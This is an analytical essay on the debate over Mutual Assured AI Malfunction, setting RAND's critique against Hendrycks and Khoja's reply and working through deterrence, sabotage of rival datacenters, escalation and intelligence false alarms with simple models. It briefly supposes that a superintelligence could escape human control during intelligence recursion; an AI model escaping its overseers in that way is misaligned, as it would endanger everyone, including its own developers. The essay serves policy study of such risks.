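# RAND's Critique of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: "Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage"

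## What MAIM proposes and what RAND's authors made of it

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, is a proposed standoff in which powerful states deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage rival AI projects. Superintelligence here means AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced the idea on 5 March 2025 and modeled its name on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI.

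Eight days later, three researchers at RAND, an American policy research organization, published *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). They praised much of the original paper but doubted that MAIM would work, and they warned that it could bring on the conflict it was supposed to prevent. That September, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety, answered them and several other critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), which defended the proposal as the most stable arrangement available. The underlying dispute is whether the kind of threat that kept nuclear powers from attacking each other could also keep them from developing a technology.

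### Deterrence and its nuclear model

To deter someone is to make an action look worse to them than not acting. Strategists distinguish two ways of doing this. Deterrence by punishment means threatening a loss that will follow whether or not the action succeeds. For example, a state that invades a province may conquer it but will lose its own cities. Deterrence by denial means threatening to make the action fail, for example by building fortifications strong enough that a sensible government would not try to invade.

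Both kinds of deterrence depend on conditions that are hard to meet. *Refining MAIM*, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists seven. There must be a red line that triggers the response, and nobody must be able to take the unwanted action without crossing it. The deterring state must have made the line clear beforehand and be able to see when it is crossed. It must have the means and the will to carry out its threat, and the other side must believe it has both. The threatened consequences must outweigh what the other side stands to gain, and the other side must be an actor that responds to incentives. MIRI uses the American position on Taiwan as an example of how loosely a state can meet some of these conditions. Washington keeps its response deliberately vague, but the implied red line, a large-scale Chinese attack, is clear enough.

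MAD is an extreme form of deterrence by punishment. Each side keeps nuclear forces, for instance on submarines or mobile launchers, that would survive a surprise attack and could then destroy the attacker. This retaliation is called a second strike, and neither side uses its weapons unless it is attacked. As long as both sides can retaliate this way, striking first is suicide. In the 2026 essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr attributes the Cold War's nuclear peace to this guarantee of retaliation.

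### From superintelligence to sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues consider the position of a state whose rival is about to build a superintelligence. A rival that keeps control of it can invent weapons faster than anyone else can counter them. Some of these, such as a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's infrastructure in one blow, would let the rival subdue opponents while leaving nuclear deterrence in place, a position the paper calls subnuclear dominance. Others would undo nuclear deterrence. If sensors could find submerged submarines, or a missile defense could stop whatever survived a first strike, opponents would lose their second strike and the rival would hold a "strategic monopoly" on power.

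If the rival loses control of the system, everyone is in danger, including its own allies. Other states therefore face a threat to their survival whether or not the rival keeps control. Assurances do little to help, since even a well-meaning government may lose control of the system or change its mind about how to use it. Hendrycks and Khoja remark that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful ends would not reassure Russia.

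*Superintelligence Strategy* cites two nuclear-age precedents for what frightened states might do. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program. Neither attack took place, so although the precedents are good evidence that such attacks are tempting, they are rather poor evidence that governments carry them out.

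*Superintelligence Strategy* attributes the suddenness of the danger to intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design their successors autonomously rather than assisting human researchers. It imagines 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace. Taken at face value, that is the labor of a million researchers, but the argument needs a far smaller gain. If research as a whole ran only ten times faster, a decade of progress would fit into a year, and a state that began recursion six months before its rival would be five years ahead, at the old pace, when the rival began. A small lead, which ordinarily matters little, could therefore matter a great deal. Humans would also supervise least during recursion, which makes it a likely point for losing control, and *Superintelligence Strategy* singles it out as an activity worth deterring.

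A worried state can interfere with a rival's AI project because frontier AI development needs enormous datacenters and chips from a fragile supply chain, and most of the companies doing it have weak security. Hendrycks and his co-authors arrange the possible responses on an escalation ladder, ordered from mild to severe, that both sides are supposed to know. Its five levels are espionage, covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks, kinetic (physical) attacks on datacenters, and broader hostilities. They call any attack on a rival's AI project a maiming attack. In their theory, no government will make a bid for dominance if every government expects such a bid to end in maiming.

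MAIM resembles MAD less closely than the acronym suggests. In a Lawfare podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks said that the name was largely an allusion and that there were many differences. The largest is timing. A nuclear power retaliates after an attack, whereas a state that carries out a MAIM threat strikes a project that has not yet harmed it. Strategists call such a strike preemptive when the danger is thought to be imminent and preventive when it is further off, and writing on MAIM uses both words. The mechanism also differs. Nuclear retaliation punishes the attacker, while sabotage mostly just denies a country superintelligence and leaves the rest of the country alone, with heavy punishment only at the top of the escalation ladder. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*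 questions whether the loss of a project is enough of a threat to deter a state.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that governments would have to work to keep the standoff stable. It proposes that they explain their escalation ladders to one another, so that a limited act of sabotage isn't mistaken for the start of a war. It also proposes building datacenters far from cities. Hendrycks explained in the interview that a saboteur can stop a datacenter without bombing it by disabling the power plant next door, but if that plant also powers a city, the sabotage becomes an attack on the city's population. He compared this separation to "city avoidance," the Cold War idea of aiming missiles at military bases instead of cities. The paper also calls for transparency, including datacenter inspections carried out partly by AI, to help governments tell dangerous projects from ordinary ones.

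They also advise against fortifying datacenters. A rival could not sabotage a bid for dominance run from a buried or heavily defended datacenter, so MAIM requires each side to stay open to attack. Hendrycks applied the same reasoning to secrets, telling Frazier and colleagues that American AI development was "basically an open book" to China. He said that securing the companies against a superpower's spies would take many years, hurt their competitiveness and make the rivalry less stable. He cited the precedent of the Open Skies Treaty, under which states accepted inspection of one another for the sake of stability.

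This sits a little awkwardly with the rest of the strategy. Besides MAIM, the strategy includes competitiveness, which covers such things as domestic chip-making and military adoption of AI, and nonproliferation, which means keeping advanced chips and AI models away from terrorists. Nonproliferation requires strong information security. Companies would therefore have to guard their models well enough to defeat a criminal gang while staying visible to a foreign intelligence service. That is possible in principle, because an intelligence service has far more resources than a gang, but the right level of security would be hard to achieve.

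### A forecast and a recommendation

Hendrycks and his co-authors make two claims about MAIM, and a reader can accept one without the other. The first is that states already behave this way, or soon will, whatever anyone recommends. The second is that states ought to maintain MAIM and make it more stable. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy calls these descriptive MAIM and normative MAIM, and observes that responses to Hendrycks and his co-authors have confused them. Delaney is one of the critics whom Hendrycks and Khoja answer.

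MAIM's proponents vary in how strongly they claim that it describes the current situation. In the paper's abstract, MAIM "already describes the strategic picture" that AI superpowers face. In the executive summary, states are "already approaching" such a dynamic. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME op-ed announcing the paper in the week of its release, describes MAIM as becoming the default regime at some later point. Two weeks after publication, Hendrycks was more cautious still, saying in the Lawfare interview that he was describing where the world might be later and was not claiming that China thought in these terms.

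The strongest version of the claim, that MAIM already exists, is hard to defend. Datacenters may already be vulnerable, and spies may already be at work in the companies that run them, but deterrence also requires the other side to know that a threat exists and what would trigger it. Nearly a year on, Mazarr saw little sign of this: American officials and AI leaders assumed that they were ahead and could stay there, and by most accounts Chinese experts saw a gradual competition with no approaching moment of strategic defeat. The claim is more plausible as a forecast, which is how Hendrycks himself put it in the interview, because fear could grow as the technology does.

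Delaney estimated the forecast's probability by breaking it into three steps, assuming the United States was in the lead. First, China would have to expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone built superintelligence, which he thought about 70 percent likely. Given that, China would have to take maiming actions that set American AI back by at least six months (60 percent). The United States would then have to back down instead of risking a world war (also 60 percent). Multiplying these probabilities gives roughly a one in four chance. The numbers are one analyst's judgments, but the breakdown shows where the forecast could fail. For example, a reader who thinks the United States would keep fighting would have to lower the estimate sharply, even if China were very afraid of disempowerment.

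Delaney judges whether MAIM is desirable by comparing it with the alternatives. The comparison depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how much better or worse a future shared between the United States and China would be than one the United States dominates. Someone who thinks safety is almost hopeless without a long pause may accept a good deal of military risk to get one, but someone more optimistic about safety will not.

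### The commentary

Rehman and colleagues published their commentary on 13 March 2025. The journal *SuperIntelligence - Robotics - Safety & Alignment* reprinted it, and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, released it as a podcast episode for its students. All three authors had previously studied deterrence and escalation. Iskander Rehman, then a senior political scientist at RAND, has since become an independent analyst. His essay for the Modern War Institute, *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, examines how AI could affect the survivability of nuclear forces. Michael Mazarr wrote *Understanding Deterrence*, one of the sources for MIRI's list of conditions. Karl Mueller has continued to study stability during the development of advanced AI.

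"Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage" commends much of the paper that proposed MAIM, which it reads as a vision of how the United States and China could compete securely and safely while AI advances. But it objects to MAIM itself. It doubts that even a believable threat of sabotage would stop a determined rival. It also warns of escalation, because two powers watching each other's laboratories for a moment of danger that neither could clearly recognize might easily strike by mistake.

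These concerns bear differently on the paper's forecast and its policy advice. If sabotage cannot hold back a determined state, both fail. The danger of escalation counts only against the advice, because a standoff can exist even if it is dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja draw on this distinction when they reply that much of what critics dislike about MAIM belongs to any race for superintelligence and would be there if nobody had proposed MAIM. Critics who cite escalation therefore have to show that following the paper's advice would increase the danger, or that some other course would reduce it. Two of the RAND authors have since tried to offer a safer course, Mazarr in his 2026 essay and Mueller with a RAND colleague in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026).

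### A change of wording, and the reply

The MAIM paper's description of sabotage changed between versions. In the executive summary of 5 March, states that fear for their survival "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects." In the version dated 14 April, they "may threaten to sabotage destabilizing AI projects for deterrence." The later wording describes a deterrence policy, since a state that threatens sabotage hopes never to carry it out, whereas the earlier wording describes what happens when there is no such policy. The target also narrowed, from competing projects in general to destabilizing ones. In the April abstract, however, rivals still respond to a bid for dominance with "preventive sabotage."

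The evidence does not suggest that RAND's commentary caused the change, although it was published between the two dates. The TIME op-ed, which came out before the commentary, already described rivals who "might turn to threatening sabotage." Hendrycks and Khoja do not mention the change in their reply.

That reply appeared on 22 September 2025 in AI Frontiers, a publication that Hendrycks edits and the Center for AI Safety funds. Hendrycks is the only one of the original paper's three authors who signed the reply, and neither Schmidt nor Wang appears to have answered RAND separately, so it is safest to attribute the defense only to him and Khoja. Khoja thought the reply had perhaps argued for the importance of AI deterrence better than the original paper did.

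It also replies to Delaney and his co-author Peter Wildeford, to David Abecassis, and to Jason Ross Arnold, whose objections differ from one another and from RAND's. Wildeford and Delaney had questioned whether any state could gain a decisive lead. Abecassis had argued that a recursion might run its course in days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Rebutting one of these objections may not weaken RAND's case. But Hendrycks and Khoja name the RAND authors and answer them directly on three questions: whether threatening sabotage is itself coercion, whether a state would give up its project under threat of losing it, and whether poor intelligence would lead to premature attacks.

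## Whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone

A state that fears sabotage can halt its superintelligence project or carry on and risk losing it to an attack. Rehman and colleagues argue, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that halting carries "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack", because the state loses its project either way. A state that carries on at least has some chance of success, so even a credible threat might not deter anyone.

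### Losing the program either way

A small calculation makes the argument precise. Let V be what a state gains if its project succeeds, L what it loses if the program ends, and q the chance that sabotage ends it. Let c be any further cost of being attacked, such as wrecked power stations or a wider war. A state that halts loses L for certain. A state that races gains V with probability 1 − q and loses L + c with probability q. On average, racing is better than halting when

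(1 − q)(V + L) > qc.

If c is zero, the right-hand side is zero and racing is the better choice for every q below 1. The prospect of losing the program doesn't deter the state, because halting would also mean giving it up. As an invented example, suppose V is 100 and L is 20. If sabotage has a 90 percent chance of success, c must exceed about 13 to deter the state. If the chance is 50 percent, c must exceed 120, which is more than the prize.

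Nuclear deterrence escapes this problem because its equivalent of c is enormous. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper on the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), gives a formula for the smallest prize that would tempt a state into a nuclear first strike:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is a fixed cost of acting. D corresponds to c, but it includes the loss of the attacker's own cities, which is far worse than the loss of some datacenters. When the enemy's forces can survive a first strike, π is close to zero, so hardly any prize is large enough to justify striking.

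The paper also finds that a state that doesn't strike in a nuclear standoff survives, while a state that holds back in an AGI race may not. Success would remove that danger as well as bring its own rewards, so fear of the rival makes V larger. MAIM offers some reassurance because a state that holds back can still sabotage its rival, but its safety then depends on how good its saboteurs are.

The cost-of-halting argument is weakest in its assumption that a state must give up its whole program to comply. MAIM is aimed at destabilizing projects, above all intelligence recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to tie their threats to such methods so that rivals choose less risky ones. A state that avoided recursion could keep its datacenters and go on developing AI, so complying might cost it nothing beyond the chance of dominance. Racing would then be better only when

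(1 − q)V > q(L + c).

With the same invented numbers, a 90 percent chance of sabotage now deters the state even if c is zero, as does any chance above five in six. Hendrycks and Khoja don't put their reply this way, but this seems to be their best answer. It works only if the permitted kind of AI development is worth having and rivals can tell it apart from a bid for dominance. Sabotage must also be fairly reliable, because at a 50 percent chance, c must still exceed 80 to deter the state.

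Hendrycks and Khoja reply more explicitly that MAIM can be useful even against a state that insists on racing, because the state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project and would have less left for research. That spending makes racing less attractive, but the protection also lowers q, the chance of sabotage. If c is zero and the alternative is to halt, cutting q from 90 to 50 percent raises the average advantage of racing from 12 to 60. The state would therefore gain from any protection that cost less than 48. Whether real protection would cost that little is an empirical question, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to be slow and expensive in the near term. If they're right, the threat would slow the state down. But the state would still be racing, so this reply doesn't resolve RAND's doubt about deterrence.

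That leaves the upper levels of the escalation ladder, which increase c. If a rival fortifies its project and refuses to negotiate, Hendrycks and Khoja write, other states "could then justifiably consider sober next steps." They don't specify the steps, but they doubt that any state would pursue dominance whatever the consequences if it expected such a response. MIRI argues that sabotage alone is probably too weak to outweigh the prize, so MAIM would have to rely on attacking things other than AI, which would turn deterrence by denial into the more dangerous deterrence by punishment.

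A more severe threat is also harder to believe, because carrying it out would be worse for the attacker. Suppose a state raises c to 120 and its rival, suspecting a bluff, lowers its estimate of q from 50 to 30 percent. If the rival's only alternative is to halt, c would then have to exceed 280 to deter it.

### Whether sabotage would work

The chance of sabotage, q, is the chance that a rival attacks multiplied by the chance that its attack succeeds. If each is 70 percent, q is only about one half. MAIM's critics at RAND and several outside analysts doubt both that a rival would attack and that its attack would succeed.

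Mazarr restated the case in 2026, writing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He concluded that the basic threat was not credible. Hendrycks and colleagues had started from the opposite premise, the "relative ease" of sabotaging a destabilizing project.

Hendrycks and Khoja defend the premise by pointing out how vulnerable AI development is. Besides the companies' weak security, they note that frontier datacenters give off too much heat to be easily buried, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. These points raise q but don't fully answer Mazarr's objection, because he is considering what an attacker would have to destroy to stop a whole country's AI development, while they are describing the weak points of a single project. His objection is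 strong if the attack is a missile campaign, but much weaker if it is sabotage by a few well-placed insiders.

MIRI doubts that the quieter methods would do much better. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could return to a version saved before the damage. MIRI also cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program. Stuxnet is perhaps the best-known example of software causing physical damage, yet it probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges within its reach. AI chips are spread across many sites and several operators, who could switch off the power before an attack spread far.

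AI projects may also become more secure. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is otherwise sympathetic to deterrence as an alternative to racing, expects large state-backed projects to become much harder to break into. If they could resist cyberattacks and other covert sabotage, MAIM would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes, which the paper considers dangerously unstable.

A state might also be unwilling to carry out the sabotage it threatens. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a rival can deter the saboteur too. In its 2018 nuclear posture review, the first Trump administration declared that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might choose to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war. Governments also regard training an AI model as normal and bombing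 a datacenter as an outrage, and MAIM requires that attitude to change. Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to change once officials grasp the danger, and they note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. That is fair, but the attitude would have to change before the critical moment, whereas nuclear strategists had the destruction of two cities to learn from.

Wildeford and Delaney credit RAND's commentary for some of their points, and much of their article compares MAIM with MAD. They list seven things that make nuclear deterrence work:

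- an unmistakable red line
- warning of an incoming attack
- certainty about who launched it
- retaliatory forces that survive
- retaliation that is very likely to succeed
- weapons that are hard to lose control of
- a shared understanding of all this

"Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage" argues that MAIM clearly lacks four of these seven conditions for deterrence (the red line, the warning, the attribution and the shared understanding) and may lack the other three.

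Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this judges MAIM by the wrong standard. They argue that sabotage comes before the danger arrives, so it needs no surviving retaliatory force. It can also deter without attribution, since a state that expects to lose its project has reason to hold back even if it never learns who was responsible. This answers two or three items on the list. Anonymity may even make an attack more likely, because a victim can't easily retaliate against an unknown enemy, although in a two-country race it could make a good guess. In the calculation, the reply supports q but not c, because an anonymous saboteur inflicts little beyond the loss of the project, which RAND argued is not enough to deter a state.

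The list also includes the chance that an attack succeeds, which matters at least as much for MAIM as for MAD. Nobody outside government seems to know the odds, and officials may not either. In August 2026, the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) was still urging the US government to consider whether diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks or physical force could feasibly keep China from reaching AGI.

### Delay instead of denial

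A quantitative model of military strikes on computing hardware gives a rough estimate of how long an attack would delay a country's development of superintelligence. The model uses forecasts of each country's computing power and of progress in software. It sets the amount of effective computing power needed to train a superintelligence, removes a share of one country's hardware, and recalculates when that country would reach superintelligence. Extensive attacks caused delays of roughly one to five years, but attacks in the last year before superintelligence caused delays of no more than three years in any scenario.

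The delays are short because countries add new chips so quickly that even the loss of 90 percent of the existing stock soon matters little. In the model, a government can also give 90 percent of the surviving hardware to its leading developer, which in some scenarios nearly offsets the damage.

These results depend on strong assumptions. In the model, the attacked country keeps building datacenters at the planned rate. Private investors might instead refuse to fund datacenters that could be attacked, although a frightened government could replace their funding. The model also covers only attacks on hardware, leaving out the cyberattacks and covert sabotage that come earlier on MAIM's escalation ladder.

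Sabotage that only delays a project is a weaker deterrent, because a state that expects to recover has less to fear. To add this effect to the earlier calculation, suppose that a sabotaged project still has a 30 percent chance of succeeding later, and that success is worth as much then as now. The table gives the extra penalty c needed to deter a state when V is 100 and L is 20.

| What complying means | What sabotage does | c needed if q is 90% | c needed if q is 50% |
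|---|---|---|---|
| Halting the program | Ends the project | 13 | 120 |
| Halting the program | Leaves a 30% chance of later success | 43 | 150 |
| Keeping the program, without a bid for dominance | Ends the project | None | 80 |
| Keeping the program, without a bid for dominance | Leaves a 30% chance of later success | 21 | 110 |

However, success may well be worth less if it comes later, and this is the best reason to think that delay could be enough. The advantage that MAIM's proponents fear comes from being far ahead. Wildeford and Delaney put China only about six months behind the United States in 2025, so a two-year setback would put the leader behind. V would then fall to the value of coming second.

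Sabotaging a rival works only if the saboteur's own project escapes damage. When both sides sabotage each other, both slow down and the leader may stay ahead. MIRI reports that this usually happened in two tabletop exercises about superintelligence, where the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other covertly and both programs continued at a slower pace. MIRI's author had yet to see a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development, but acknowledged that the sample was small.

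### Finishing first

Mazarr also argues that a state that reaches superintelligence before an attack arrives will be able to prevent the attack, which gives it a kind of veto over its rival's strategy. If so, q is the chance that sabotage succeeds before the state reaches superintelligence, and the state can reduce q by going faster. The threat of sabotage could therefore lead states to speed up, although it was meant to slow them down.

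Hendrycks and Khoja don't answer this point directly, but they answer Abecassis's related worry about a very fast recursion. They say most projections allow months or years between the start of recursion and superintelligence, which would give rivals plenty of time. MIRI finds a shorter gap plausible and notes that a state that waits for recursion to begin has waited about as long as it can. A state that acted earlier would have weaker evidence that an attack was necessary.

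It is also unclear how much protection a new superintelligence would give. Delaney thinks even a superintelligent system might struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence. Governments can cut nuclear command systems off from outside networks, and an attempt to disable an arsenal could still leave dozens of working warheads. A state with such a system could not block every attack, and it would not have won the total dominance that made the race worth the risk, so V would fall as q rose. Both changes favor deterrence, but they weaken the fear that is supposed to motivate the sabotage.

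Mazarr's objection is hard to reconcile with the rest of his essay. A veto requires a recognizable endpoint, but he argues a few paragraphs later that superintelligence will probably arrive through many small steps, unevenly across fields, with no single moment at which one state could impose its will. The most charitable reading is that he accepts MAIM's picture of a sudden leap for the sake of argument, to show that the strategy would fail even then. That is a legitimate way to argue, but it makes the objection much weaker in the gradual world he expects, where he would say nobody has much reason to launch the attack.

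### How likely is it to slow anyone down?

Expected values may be a poor guide to what governments do, and MIRI sees this as a point in MAIM's favor. Leaders are often risk-averse, so a government might give up a project that was very likely to fail, even if the possible gain was large enough to make it worthwhile on average.

In the case RAND describes, however, risk aversion doesn't make the threat a deterrent. If a state loses exactly as much by halting as by being sabotaged, racing can never leave it worse off than halting, so even the most cautious government should race. Caution favors halting only if an attack does additional damage or if a state that complies can keep its program. MIRI adds that fear may make leaders reckless, particularly if they believe that a rival is about to win. It judged MAIM against seven conditions for deterrence and concluded that the proposal was unlikely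 to provide an effective or stable deterrent.

MIRI also argues that deterrence is harder because private companies do most frontier AI development. The threat of sabotage can influence a government that is deciding whether to start a program. But when companies are already racing, the race continues unless the government intervenes, and it may choose not to for fear of spoiling its chance of winning. Delaney acknowledges that treating the United States as a single decision-maker is a simplification, but expects Washington would take more control if China began to sabotage American companies.

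Delaney gives the most explicit forecast of whether MAIM would work, estimating a roughly one in four chance that threats or acts of sabotage slow AI development by at least six months, and quite possibly much longer. This is a much lower bar than preventing superintelligence. It also differs from deterrence, because the estimate's second step requires China to carry out attacks that set American AI back, while a perfectly effective threat would make attacks unnecessary.

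The answer also depends on what counts as sabotage. In the comments on Delaney's essay, one reader put the three steps at 90, 95 and 70 percent for milder measures such as cyberattacks, which multiply to about 60 percent. The reader put the chance of direct strikes at only 20 percent, and substituting that figure for the 95 lowers the total to about 13 percent. The reader expected low-level sabotage to persist until training became cheap enough to hide or security became too good to penetrate, delaying superintelligence by a few years at most.

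Another reader doubted even Delaney's first step. This reader argued that the aging party officials who run China would find talk of superintelligence outlandish, and that the heads of Chinese technology companies would always be ready to assure them that their companies were only a little behind. Officials who believed that would see no reason to risk a war.

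## Whether the standoff would be stable

If governments came to fear a rival's superintelligence as much as MAIM requires, they might also sabotage projects that posed no danger to them. Mazarr considers this a worse fault than the weakness of the deterrent, because two nuclear powers would be threatening to start a war over something neither could see clearly.

### Striking first and striking second

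Under mutual assured destruction, a government whose submarines could retaliate after any attack had little need to act on a doubtful warning, so it could wait fairly safely. Waiting is dangerous under MAIM because a state that delays too long may find that its rival has a superintelligence and that its own nuclear weapons no longer protect it.

Mazarr writes that MAIM "inverts" the logic of MAD by institutionalizing first strikes. He acknowledges that both superpowers explored first-strike weapons, but thinks their senior leaders always understood that a large nuclear attack would be futile.

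Hendrycks and Khoja accept the description but, as in their reply to Wildeford and Delaney, deny that MAIM should be judged against MAD. They compare MAIM to America's efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program, and add that MAD itself has survived even though its assumptions have not fit reality neatly. They also give MAIM the more modest goal of holding off destabilizing projects for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

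This answer is weaker on stability than on deterrence. Second-strike forces removed the reward for going first, and a strategy that leaves that reward in place needs another way to make waiting safe. Hendrycks and colleagues also invited the comparison by writing in the original paper that MAIM's stability "can be paralleled" with MAD's. Hendrycks and Khoja now call the parallel pedagogical, and if it is only that, the Cold War's peaceful end is not evidence that MAIM would be stable.

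The Iranian example shows that a government can keep up a campaign of preemption for years. But Iran, unlike China and the United States, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The outcome has not been calm either. In March 2026, during its conflict with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon datacenters in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

Under MAIM, a state that loses a datacenter can attack one in return. Karl Mueller, who co-wrote the RAND commentary, doubts that this would restrain a state that is behind. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he compares such an exchange to a chess player giving up a rook to take the opponent's queen. On this view, the state that is behind has the most reason to attack and would lose less than its rival if each destroyed one of the other's datacenters.

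### What a rival can see

The RAND commentary warns that the standoff could escalate because "the critical moment of danger" in a rival's AI development would be hard to recognize. Each government would watch the other with an intensity "verging on paranoia," misperception would be likely, and the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror." Mazarr repeats these passages in his 2026 essay and adds that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack.

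Delaney agrees that superintelligence has no discrete threshold and argues that the gap between the two countries is what matters. A one-week lead might not matter at all. The danger is therefore harder for analysts to judge, because it depends on how fast both programs are moving. Analysts who underrate their own country's program will see an ordinary rival as a threat.

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold describes the difficulty more fully in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, August 2025), giving two ways the United States could misjudge China's progress. American officials might see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it was pulling ahead and begin sabotage, when China was only preparing a nationwide cloud-computing service. Or American spies might miss a powerful new model architecture and do nothing while China built a superintelligence.

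Arnold thinks both mistakes are likely because the things a foreign power can count most easily, such as chips and datacenters, are poor measures of progress. Better algorithms or more efficient use of data can matter as much and barely show up in satellite images. His main example is DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model of January 2025, which cost much less to develop than leading American models and surprised senior officials in Washington. R1 is good evidence that intelligence agencies can miss an advance, but weaker evidence that such a miss would be fatal, since it did not give China dominance.

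There are also many labs to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen in America working on frontier models, several of them spread over many sites. He thinks China has the easier task, because American labs are lax about security and Chinese ones are harder to infiltrate, although China's habit of releasing open models helps American analysts somewhat. Spying can itself cause trouble, because a spy who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence has probably also learned something about how to build it, and the rival can't tell which the spy came for. A state that fears sabotage also has reason to spread false information that understates its progress, so its rival may come to distrust reassuring evidence even when it is true.

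Arnold's worst case is a spiral in which each government expects its rival to attack if the rival suspects a breakthrough, concludes that it should attack first, and knows that the rival is reasoning the same way. This could happen even if neither side is close to superintelligence.

### How often an alarm would be false

Misperception is a problem even for competent intelligence services, as an invented example shows. Suppose a rival makes a real bid for dominance in 1 of every 50 periods, and a service detects 90 percent of these bids but also raises a false alarm in 10 percent of the safe periods. Over 1,000 periods, it would detect 18 of the 20 real bids and raise 98 false alarms in the 980 safe periods. Only 18 of its 116 alarms, or about 16 percent, would be real, because safe periods are so much more common.

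The table compares this with three variations.

| How the state watches | Dangers caught | False alarms in safe periods | Real and false alarms per 1,000 periods | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary intelligence | 90% | 10% | 18 and 98 | 16% |
| Nervous intelligence, with a lower bar for alarm | 99% | 30% | 20 and 294 | 6% |
| Intelligence with inspections | 90% | 1% | 18 and 10 | 65% |
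| Ordinary intelligence that needs two independent alarms | 81% | 1% | 16 and 10 | 62% |

In practice, what RAND calls "paranoia" would look like the nervous intelligence service, which misses almost nothing but raises about 15 false alarms in every 16. MAIM also makes a false alarm more likely because two states are watching each other. If each wrongly raises an alarm in 10 percent of safe periods and their mistakes are independent, at least one of them does so in 19 percent.

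Whether a government should attack on an alarm depends on what it stands to lose. Let p be the chance that the alarm is real, M the cost of failing to stop a real bid, and F the cost of attacking a harmless project. Leaving aside the chance that the attack fails, attacking looks better than waiting when

pM > (1 − p)F.

With ordinary intelligence, attacking makes sense only if M is more than about five times F. That condition is hard to meet if F includes a possible nuclear war. But a government that expects permanent subjugation could still judge that M is large enough, and it would then attack on alarms that are false five times out of six.

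The political scientist James Fearon gives a reason to think M is smaller than that. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to make a disarming nuclear strike reliable. The attacker could never test such a complex operation in realistic conditions, and the defender could use decoys and move its launchers at random. A government that accepted this argument could safely wait. Mueller warns, however, that what leaders believe about the technology matters more than what it can do.

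Inspections reduce the number of false alarms. With them, a government that would strike on any alarm makes 10 mistaken attacks per 1,000 periods instead of 98. But inspections also raise the chance that an alarm is real from 16 percent to 65 percent. A government that would have ignored the less reliable alarms might well act on the more reliable ones, and it would still be wrong about a third of the time.

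States may also refuse the inspections. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who study arms control, say AI falls in a "dead zone" for such agreements. Inspectors could visit a nuclear power plant without learning much about a country's other forces, but to find out what an AI system was for, they would need to see its code, its training data and how its owners used it. Vaynman and Volpe are concerned with telling military AI from civilian AI. MAIM's inspectors would only need to determine whether a datacenter is running automated AI research or serving customers, which might be easier to do without exposing secrets. Hendrycks and Khoja describe recent work on verification, including ways to confirm where chips are, as early but promising. Arnold objects that the original paper relies partly on AI-assisted verification that doesn't yet exist and might arrive too late.

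### Whether red lines would help

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence recursion is a usable red line, and that crossing it would clearly warrant disruption. They agree that a threshold such as "AGI" would be too vague to guide anyone. Jacob Stokes's CNAS report *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) uses almost exactly that threshold when it raises the possibility of strikes on Chinese datacenters. Stokes has also urged American agencies to start working out what intelligence findings would justify such an attack, which suggests that the agencies have no settled answer.

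Recursion is a better red line than AGI because it gives analysts something definite to look for. A stockpile of chips alone would no longer raise an alarm. But recursion differs from AI-assisted research only in how much of the work people still do, and the same chips can run both. Satellite photographs would not show the difference, though someone inside the company could probably tell. The red line would therefore reduce false alarms most for a state that already had good access to its rival's labs.

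Hendrycks and Khoja also say that most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion. If they are right, real crossings might be much more common than in the example. If there were a real danger in one period out of five, about 69 percent of the alarms from ordinary intelligence would be correct. But if each period were a month, a state would have good cause to sabotage its rival two or three times a year, and it would be hard to call that standoff stable.

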